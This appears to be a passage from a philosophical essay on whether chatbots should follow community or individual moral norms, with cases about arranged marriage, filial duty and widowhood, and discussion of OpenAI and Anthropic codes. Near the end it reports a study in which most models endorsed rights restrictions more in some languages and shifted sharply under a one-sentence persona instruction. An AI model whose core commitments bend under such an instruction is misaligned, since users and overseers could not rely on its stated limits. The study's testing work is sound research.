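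Other rules both protect a group from outsiders and restrict its own members. Limits on English protect French speakers from the English-speaking majority, but they also bind French speakers who would prefer to use English. Similarly, a village might want its school's tutor to teach only in the local language, against the wishes of parents who think English would help their children find work. The distinction between protection and restriction doesn't settle such cases, so someone has to judge how much the rule protects the group and how much it burdens the members who object.

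Some philosophers would allow communities more control if members can leave. In *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism*, Kymlicka compares three views of what being able to leave requires. Chandran Kukathas thinks a legal right to leave is enough. Joseph Raz thinks people must also know about the alternatives and have the skills to succeed elsewhere. Okin thinks the state must also remove sexist practices that make it hard for women to leave.

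Raz's version matters for AI because a chatbot may be the easiest way for the daughter to learn what jobs, laws and help exist outside the village. If the village controls what the chatbot tells her, it also controls whether she can really leave. A community that justifies its authority by members' right to leave can't consistently filter out this information.

The right to leave can also help members who stay. Okin borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's argument that people have more influence within a relationship when they can easily end it. If a husband can divorce easily and his wife can't, he has more power when they disagree. The daughter's parents may listen to her more carefully if they know she could leave.

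Yet leaving is a poor remedy for someone who loves her community and wants it to change. Herr's *A Third World Feminist Defense of Multiculturalism* discusses women from ethnic minorities who vehemently defend their non-liberal cultures against outside critics. An adviser who treats every such woman as a victim in need of rescue ignores her views. But she doesn't speak for the women in her community who object, and she may herself object to a custom while opposing outsiders who want to abolish it. Wainryb and Turiel's interviews with Druze women showed that people may obey a rule they think unfair, so an adviser shouldn't take obedience or loyalty as agreement.

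Sociocentric critics may reject the whole approach because it measures a community by how freely its members can leave. Kymlicka describes the communitarian view that a healthy community balances individual choice against the protection of a shared way of life. He replies that most minorities in Western democracies share the majority's liberal principles and mainly want recognition for their language and identity. His claim covers only Western democracies, so a developer can't use it to decide what to do in a village where most people reject those principles.

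### A user in Berlin with parents in Lahore

Many users belong to more than one community. Suppose a woman lives in Berlin, and her parents in Lahore have found a man they would like her to marry. He seems kind, she is free to refuse, and she asks a chatbot in English whether she should agree. A developer who wants the chatbot to follow her community's norms has at least five ways to choose which community that is.

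| What the system follows | What it gets right | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Her location | German law and local services apply to her | Its moral advice would change if she asked from Lahore airport |
| Her language | She understands the answer | English says almost nothing about her views on marriage |
| The identity she states | She has told it what background may matter | "My family is Pakistani" may be information, not a request for Pakistani norms |
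| Her own values | She is the one who would be married | She may be asking because she doesn't know what she values most |
| Her relatives' values | Her decision affects them | It knows them only through her, and her mother and father may disagree |

The signals a company can detect most easily, location and language, are the weakest guides to her morals. Some people in Berlin would never consider an arranged marriage, and others are happy in one. Kymlicka notes that most philosophers with liberal views like his would let a state insist on liberal norms when immigrants force people to marry. But her parents aren't forcing her, so even a chatbot that applied this standard would have no reason to treat the proposal as a danger. If she grew up in Berlin, she also never chose to migrate, and Kymlicka's theory relies on that choice.

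Her stated identity is more useful if the chatbot lets her explain what she means by it. She might want to know how her father's family will interpret a refusal, which requires accurate information about them. Or she might want advice from a religious point of view that she shares. A system that switches to "Pakistani values" whenever she mentions Pakistan will treat these two requests as the same.

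The chatbot could learn her own values by asking her or by drawing on what she has told it before. The second method is more convenient but riskier. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that contextual information is often personal and that systems that use it need strong privacy protection. If she shares a tablet with her brother, a remark about her doubts could reach her parents before she is ready to tell them.

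Her relatives' claims are harder to dismiss. A sociocentric reasoner could say that a marriage joins two families and that her parents' judgment should therefore count for a lot. The chatbot can take this into account by asking what the match means to them and what would be lost if she refused. But being affected by a decision doesn't always give someone the right to make it. The man is also affected, and nobody would conclude that he may decide for her.

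The conflict gets worse if her father consults the same chatbot in Lahore and it follows local norms in each city. It would tell the daughter that the choice is hers, and tell her father that a good daughter accepts her parents' choice and that he should press her harder. The company would then be advising both sides under incompatible rules, and each could quote the chatbot against the other. Following the community's norms can't settle the dispute, because the father and daughter disagree about which community's norms apply. The chatbot would do better to tell both of them the same thing about her right to refuse, and explain to each how the other sees the matter.

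All five guides are useful. The chatbot can use her location to work out which laws apply, her language to decide how to write, and what she says about her family to choose what to explain. But none of the five identifies a community with the authority to decide what she hears about her own marriage.

### Could each user choose?

A simpler proposal is to let the user decide. The daughter could ask for a Confucian, Catholic or secular view, or for several side by side, and the chatbot would follow her instructions unless they endangered someone else. The developer would no longer have to identify her community or its spokesman. It also protects dissenters, because a woman who rejects her village's norms can choose others, even if her neighbours keep the village's.

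Letting users choose an AI's moral outlook protects them only if they can really choose. A user who never opens the settings will get a default that someone else chose, and a wife whose husband set up her phone may get his choice. Children are a harder case, because parents normally choose for them. Raz thinks that children in minority groups must learn about the wider society and acquire general skills, and Kukathas objects to this. They would presumably also disagree about whether parents may lock a twelve-year-old's AI tutor into one moral outlook.

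The proposal also makes the moral assumption that each person has the final say over whose morality she hears. A sociocentric critic need not accept this. If a daughter is answerable to her family for how she lives, she may also be answerable to them for whose advice she seeks. Saying that she is free to choose her family's outlook doesn't answer the critic, because it treats her duties as optional.

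The critic can add that individual choices can't preserve some things people value. The philosopher Charles Taylor calls some goods "irreducibly social". His example is the French language in Quebec, which survives only if future generations still identify as French speakers. A village's practice of caring for the old may be similar. Parents who spend their savings on their children's education rely on a general expectation that the children will look after them later. If every daughter can pick an adviser that tells her she owes nothing, that expectation may weaken even for families who want to keep it.

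Individualists have two replies. Kymlicka values cultures because they give people meaningful options and a sense of who they are. On the liberal view he describes, if members no longer find a practice worthwhile, the community has no interest of its own that entitles it to stop them from abandoning the practice. This reply will convince only those who already think that a community matters because of what it does for individuals. The second, more practical reply is that particular people always exercise a community's authority, and someone must explain why the elders' judgment should bind the daughter. Even a critic who believes in unchosen duties may doubt that a company can identify the right elders.

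Even if the daughter may choose her adviser, it doesn't follow that she may choose her duties, just as a patient who may choose her doctor can't choose her illness. A sociocentric critic could therefore accept user choice as a rule for chatbots while denying that consent is the basis of morality. He might think that a daughter should come to understand her duties instead of having a machine recite them, or that letting others control her chatbot would give them too much power.

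He could still fairly complain that a user can keep changing the outlook until the chatbot tells her what she wanted to hear, as people have always done with friends and priests. A chatbot can make this harder by mentioning a serious objection from outside the outlook she has chosen, such as what her parents would say to a secular adviser or what a friend in Berlin would say to a religious one. She would then know about the objection, even if she chose to ignore it.

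## Could one code keep a fixed core and leave the rest to communities?

A chatbot that lets users choose its moral outlook still needs some rules that no user can change, or a man could pick an outlook that approves of locking up his sister. Developers who want to respect local norms therefore tend to end up with a layered code, in which a fixed core applies everywhere and users or communities decide the rest. The hard part is finding a rule for what belongs in the core, because people who agree that there should be one can disagree completely about its contents. A core that forbids only genocide and slavery would let the daughter's village decide nearly everything about her, while one that includes every freedom a Californian lawyer might claim for her would let it decide almost nothing.

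### Thick and thin morality

In *Thick and Thin* (1994), the political philosopher Michael Walzer recalls television pictures of a 1989 march in Prague, where some of the marchers carried signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He understood at once that they wanted officials to stop lying and the police to stop arresting people arbitrarily. He didn't need to know Czech history to see this, though an outsider would need to know a good deal of it to join an argument about how to run the country's hospitals. Walzer calls the part of morality that outsiders can share "thin", and the full morality of a particular society "thick".

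In his view, each society's morality was thick from the beginning, not a thin morality with local customs added, and its overlap with others becomes visible mainly when people face an outrage such as tyranny or torture. A thin morality is therefore too sparse to live by. The rule "Do not coerce anyone" forbids the daughter's relatives to hide her passport, but it doesn't settle whether she should take the job. A chatbot with only a core could give almost no advice to most people who want it.

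In "Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights", Charles Taylor explains how societies with different thick moralities could accept the same core. He separates rules of conduct from the reasons people give for them. A Western liberal may oppose torture because it violates a person's autonomy. Reforming Buddhists in Thailand, one of Taylor's examples, can oppose it because they believe in non-violence. Each may think the other's reason is mistaken and still support the same ban.

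People can also oppose forced marriage for different reasons. A follower of Kant would say that the family is using the daughter as a means to its own ends. On Thaddeus Metz's account of *ubuntu*, people who coerce each other do not share a way of life. Many Muslim jurists hold that a marriage contract needs the bride's consent. A developer can put a rule against forced marriage in the core without deciding which of these reasons is best.

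But people interpret a shared rule in light of their own reasons for accepting it. Someone who opposes forced marriage because each person's life is her own may think that months of tears and reproaches also make consent worthless. Another person, who opposes it because unwilling couples make bad marriages, may see nothing wrong with a little pressure if the couple will probably be happy. Both would object to a family locking the daughter in her room, but they may disagree about a mother who refuses to eat until her daughter consents. Taylor's kind of consensus is most reliable for flagrant cases, which is a reason to keep the core short.

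### Is the core itself individualistic?

Human rights are the usual candidate for the core, but critics object that they are just the morality of individualist societies. In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (2025), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh discusses a version of this objection by Pak-Hang Wong (not the moderate relativist David Wong). Western countries have often shaped the human rights agenda, and people interpret the same right in conflicting ways. More fundamentally, cultures that emphasise the community may not give much importance to individual rights such as privacy. If this is correct, a code with human rights as its core would let communities decide everything except the matters that individualists care about most.

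One reply Coeckelbergh considers comes from the theologian Hans Küng, who proposed a minimal global ethics of dignity, rights, solidarity and peace, arguing that humanity faces common dangers. Coeckelbergh thinks this doesn't meet Wong's concern, since not everyone would start from dignity or rights. "Dignity" may also be too vague to guide anyone. He cites critics who point out that people have used it both to defend and to oppose robots that care for the elderly, so the daughter couldn't use it to decide whether a machine could take her place.

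In the other reply, Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro argue that cultures should find common ground through dialogue instead of fixing it in advance. Human rights could then be one part of a broader framework. Coeckelbergh is more sympathetic to this, though he doubts that governments will listen to each other in the present political climate. Dialogue is a good way to revise a core, but it can't replace one, because a company has to release its chatbot before the dialogue ends. Dialogue also does little good if the daughters are afraid to speak, so some protection against violence has to come first.

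Human rights also leave more room for duties than the objection implies. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, calls the family the fundamental unit of society and states that everyone has duties to the community. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which nearly every African state has ratified, goes much further and includes a duty to respect one's parents at all times and to maintain them in case of need. Someone can therefore accept human rights and still think the daughter owes her parents support.

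But the core isn't neutral. A rule against forced marriage gives the daughter a veto, and a family that believes marriages are for families to arrange loses some of its authority. Supporters of the rule have to argue that it's right, or at least that wrongly imposing it would do less harm than wrongly leaving it out. They can't honestly present it as a compromise in which nobody loses anything. I think this defence succeeds for a short list of serious harms. People have an interest in not being beaten or locked up whether or not they hold an individualistic theory of the self, and members of close-knit groups may need protection most when the group turns against them.

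The objection is much stronger against a long list. For example, a rule that a chatbot never passes a woman's conversations to her relatives could save her from violence anywhere in the world, but requiring the chatbot to encourage her to keep her salary secret from her parents would only export a custom.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, already includes some individualism in a section that neither businesses nor users can override. In an example illustrating that section, a user who is losing interest in a man asks whether to break up with him, and the approved answer begins "Only you can decide what's right for you". That is sensible advice about a boyfriend, but a sociocentric reasoner might not accept it about a husband, or about a job that would take a daughter away from her parents. The example influences how people will read the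 rule, though it isn't a rule itself.

### What companies have fixed

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, published on 6 February 2026, sets out the company's policy on localisation. Some limits apply to every use of its models. For instance, OpenAI will not let them enable persecution or mass surveillance, or help anyone manipulate people on a large scale. In products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, localisation may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, each affected answer must indicate what kind of information is missing and why. The company was already testing a version of ChatGPT that follows local curricula for students in Estonia.

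On moral questions, OpenAI draws a line much like Walzer's. It wants its models to state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. On questions such as euthanasia, it wants them generally to describe the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. One of its examples concerns the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why communities value these councils and mentions that some of their rulings have conflicted with human rights standards. OpenAI rejects an answer claiming that modern courts should probably replace the councils.

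OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company fixes only a small set of rules and lets people change most of the others. If its models followed only instructions that fit OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be making moral judgments on a very broad scale. This is a good argument for a short core, though a company still makes moral judgments when it chooses defaults that most users will never change.

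The largest gap in the policy is that OpenAI exempts legal compliance from its promise that localisation will not override the more important rules. A government can therefore change what ChatGPT tells people by passing a law, and the main remaining protection is the notice that something is missing. A woman who knows that her chatbot can't discuss divorce can look elsewhere, but the notice helps her much less if every other source she can reach is under the same law.

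### A ChatGPT for the Emirates

A report published on the same day as the policy suggests how the policy might come under strain. In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, Albergotti (2026) wrote on the news site Semafor that OpenAI was adapting ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates with G42, an AI company whose chairman is the UAE president's brother. OpenAI officials told him the new version was for the government's own use. The more troubling details come only from unnamed sources, who said it would accommodate the country's political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. The global version would remain available, with notices where Emirati law blocked an answer.

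OpenAI's promise about facts covers products it offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages organisations that buy its services to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to. A version for civil servants might therefore favour the monarchy without breaking that promise. The ban on manipulation would still apply, but it isn't obvious whether a slanted briefing for an official counts as manipulation. An official who uses the system to draft letters could also pass the slant on to citizens who never chose that version and see no notice about it.

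OpenAI's ties with the Emirates have grown since then. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the crown prince of Abu Dhabi in November 2026, and the two sides signed a series of deals. Gulf News' *80% of young adults use ChatGPT weekly, OpenAI executive says* (2026) quotes the company's regional policy lead as saying that the UAE had become the third region, after the United States and Europe, where OpenAI's models could run locally. He discussed sovereignty in terms of where the processing happens, which affects who can access the data but not what the model tells people about the monarchy.

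As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the custom version is in use or what political content it has. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August, but the summary of the changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) does not mention localisation. The Emirati project is therefore a reason to ask for more disclosure, but it isn't yet evidence that OpenAI has broken its own rules.

### Other codes

Anthropic trains its model, Claude, on a document it calls a constitution. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), the May 2023 version had 58 principles from sources that included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution that relies mainly on Claude's judgment but absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping anyone make biological weapons. Where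 moral traditions disagree, Anthropic wants Claude to look for terms that a wide range of people could accept, and to be wary of making the world less diverse.

The daughter's choice falls far outside those prohibitions, so Claude has to weigh it case by case. This should help it respond to details that no rule covers. But neither she nor her parents can look up how much weight it will give to duty, and an outsider would find it hard to prove that it had weighed the matter badly.

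The Chinese state puts a thick morality in the core. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to uphold "core socialist values". The official list of twelve includes patriotism, harmony, freedom and equality. In Walzer's account, a society's understanding of harmony would be part of its own thick morality, and its members could argue about it. Chinese developers have to treat the official understanding as fixed, so the requirement is specific to one country but uniform for more than a billion people. Judging by Haslett's comparison of Chinese and American models, the requirement has had little effect on the general moral outlook of the Chinese models.

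The closest thing to a worldwide agreement is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which all 193 member states of UNESCO, including China, adopted in November 2021. It starts from human rights and human dignity, but it also includes the value of "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies", as Coeckelbergh notes. This looks like the consensus Taylor hoped for, but it isn't binding, and governments can adopt a text while disagreeing about what it requires. For example, the Recommendation rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance, yet several of the states that adopted it use AI to watch their citizens on a huge scale.

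### Does the core hold in every language?

A rule isn't fixed if a model stops following it when asked in Hindi. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models defend human rights equally in eight languages. They used GPT-4.1 to write 144 stories in which a government limits a right, one for each combination of 24 articles of the Universal Declaration, two levels of restriction (minor or severe) and three settings (normal times, civil unrest or the aftermath of a natural disaster). Translation brought the total to 1,152. Eleven models wrote a paragraph about each story, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it).

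Most models endorsed restrictions significantly more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, an old model, varied the most, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. In Zulu, the averages ranged from 1.74 for Claude to 4.30 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Endorsing a restriction is sometimes right, as when a government limits freedom of movement by ordering people out of a flooded valley. The models were more willing to accept restrictions after natural disasters. But asking in Hindi instead of English doesn't change whether a flood justifies an evacuation, so the differences between languages are more worrying than the average scores.

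Instructions moved the models even more than language did. Samway and colleagues told them to act as a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority. In English, the gap between these two conditions averaged 3.10 points on a scale spanning only four points. Google's Gemma 3 averaged 2.27 without instructions and close to 5 when told to defend authority. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction. A model can evidently keep a fixed core under a one-sentence instruction, but most of these models didn't.

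The models also accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones, which gives Wong's objection some support. The first group includes the right that matters most to the daughter's parents, the right to an adequate standard of living, which in the Universal Declaration mentions security in widowhood and old age. But freedom of movement and property, which the study counts as civil and political rights, were among the rights on which the models most readily accepted limits.

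These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The researchers translated the stories by machine and translated the answers back into English before scoring them, so some differences may come from the translation. Two people who scored a sample of 100 answers gave the same score to only 56%, though they were within one point on 95%. All the stories are about governments, so the study can't show whether a model would protect a daughter from her family.

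### Why a road needs one rule

Some decisions call for a common rule even if no basic right is at stake. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German government published 20 rules for automated driving. Under these rules, cars may not be programmed to choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition in an unavoidable accident, but programming that generally reduces the number of injuries may be acceptable. The commission's position conflicts with the Moral Machine players' preference for saving the young.

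Suppose German cars followed their owners' moral traditions instead. An old man crossing a street in Cologne would be safer in front of some cars than others, and he couldn't tell which ones. He never agreed to any owner's tradition, and he can't opt out of it. The public needs one rule for each road, set by an authority that answers to everyone who uses that road. France could choose a different rule for French roads as long as it stayed within the core, so it could not, for instance, require cars to be programmed to aim for foreigners.

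Advice about one's parents usually isn't like this, because two neighbours in Cologne can get different answers about filial duty without putting each other in danger. The relevant difference is who bears the consequences, not whether the conversation is private, since a man who asks in private how to track his wife's phone is making a decision about her safety.

### Rules for professions

Lehrer (2025), in *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System*, suggests that developers can vary some moral rules by profession instead of culture. A doctor has to admit a mistake to the patient, but the doctor's lawyer may have to advise silence. Neither code is wrong, because the two professions have different responsibilities. Lehrer, who runs the R Street Institute, an American think tank, wants AI systems for surgery or engineering to follow the code of their field, with some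 form of licensing. He would let general-purpose systems develop various moral outlooks, including cultural ones, within the law.

Professional codes are specific, people have tested them on hard cases, and a patient who consults a medical system knows which code applies. Lehrer also worries that if every AI system had the same morality, one flaw could spread through billions of them. That is a good reason for variety, though a surgical code that every hospital's system followed would carry the same risk on a smaller scale.

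Professional codes don't remove the cultural question, however. In some countries, doctors have often told a patient's family about a terminal illness before telling the patient, or instead of telling her. A medical AI would have to follow either that practice or the rule that the patient hears first. No profession has a code for the daughter's question, since people have traditionally taken such questions to relatives, friends and priests.

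### Four requests

Based on the arguments so far, a developer could test each request as follows. If an answer would help someone coerce another person, or seriously harm someone who hasn't accepted the risk, the fixed core applies. The core also requires accurate facts when the user needs them to make a decision. If strangers who can't opt out share the consequences, as on a road, public rules apply. Otherwise, the answer may follow local norms, as long as the user can ask for a different outlook.

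The developer can limit disputes about whether dishonour is a serious harm by counting as serious only the harms that people in nearly every tradition fear for themselves, such as injury, confinement and destitution. The table applies this test to four requests.

| Request | Fixed everywhere | Open to local norms |
|---|---|---|
| A daughter asks whether to take a job abroad against her parents' wishes | Accurate facts about care; no help for relatives who would stop her by force | Whether the answer starts with her hopes or her parents' needs |
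| A widow asks whether she may eat fish | The truth about what fish does to the body | What the diet means and whether it honours her husband |
| A son asks whether to report his father's thefts | No false testimony; protection for people still in danger | Whether to volunteer what he knows about a minor offence |
| A father asks how to get his daughter to accept a husband | No threats, lies or confinement | Whether parents should propose a match and argue for it |

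The core settles least in the career case. In the village, the chatbot might begin by asking who would look after her parents, and in Berlin by asking what she wants from her career. Either opening is fine if the chatbot goes on to the other question. But the core protects her parents as well as her. If her father can't feed himself and nobody else will come, leaving tomorrow would endanger him, and the chatbot should tell her so plainly in both places. That doesn't mean she has to provide the care herself.

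The chatbot should tell the widow that there is no good evidence that eating fish makes widows want to remarry. It can also explain why people in her community keep the rule, and that some of them may do so for reasons unrelated to desire. If she decides to keep avoiding fish, it can help her get enough protein from milk and pulses without trying to change her mind.

Suppose the temple wants an assistant that explains only the temple's teaching. Lehrer describes a Jewish assistant, Rebbe.io, that draws only on rabbinic sources. Such a limit is acceptable when people know what they are using and can ask elsewhere. The temple's assistant still should not invent medical facts or help a brother-in-law punish the widow by withholding her meals.

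Confucius thought that a son should cover for a father who steals a sheep, and modern law makes some allowance for this feeling. German law lets people refuse to testify against close relatives and doesn't punish them for shielding a relative from prosecution. Since 2013, Chinese courts have been unable to force a defendant's parents, spouse or children to appear as witnesses. American federal courts generally don't exempt parents and children from testifying against each other. A chatbot can explain these differences and treat a son's silence about a small past theft as a choice on which reasonable people disagree.

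The chatbot can't help the son lie in court, whatever the local view of loyalty. Its answer also changes if someone else is being punished for the father's crime. If a shop assistant has gone to prison for thefts the father committed, she is suffering a serious harm that the son could end. The chatbot should tell him that family loyalty doesn't justify leaving her there, and help him find a lawyer. The same applies if the father's crime was violent and he is likely to be violent again.

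The Universal Declaration of Human Rights requires the "free and full consent" of both spouses to a marriage. A father may ask the chatbot to help him tell his daughter that he has met a kind man and hopes she will consider marrying him. The chatbot can write this message in any community, and in some it might add what the match would mean to her grandparents. It should refuse to write a threat to take away her passport or to falsely claim that her mother is ill.

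The hard cases lie between these. Suppose the daughter's mother really is ill with worry, or her father is thinking of ending his support for her studies. A true statement about her mother's distress isn't a threat, but ten such messages a day might wear the daughter down until her consent means little. A threat to withdraw money is worse if it would leave her with nowhere to live. People who oppose forced marriage for different reasons will disagree about which kinds of pressure are acceptable, and a short core can't resolve that disagreement. The chatbot could help the father describe his wife's distress once, in a message that makes clear the daughter may refuse.

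If the daughter is the one asking, the chatbot should find out what would happen if she said no. If her parents would be hurt but would accept it, she can weigh their wishes by whatever outlook she prefers. If they might beat her or take her abroad and leave her there, the chatbot should first tell her how to get help safely, whatever norms it otherwise follows. If she doesn't know how they would react, it should give her this information before she refuses, because she may not be able to ask afterwards.
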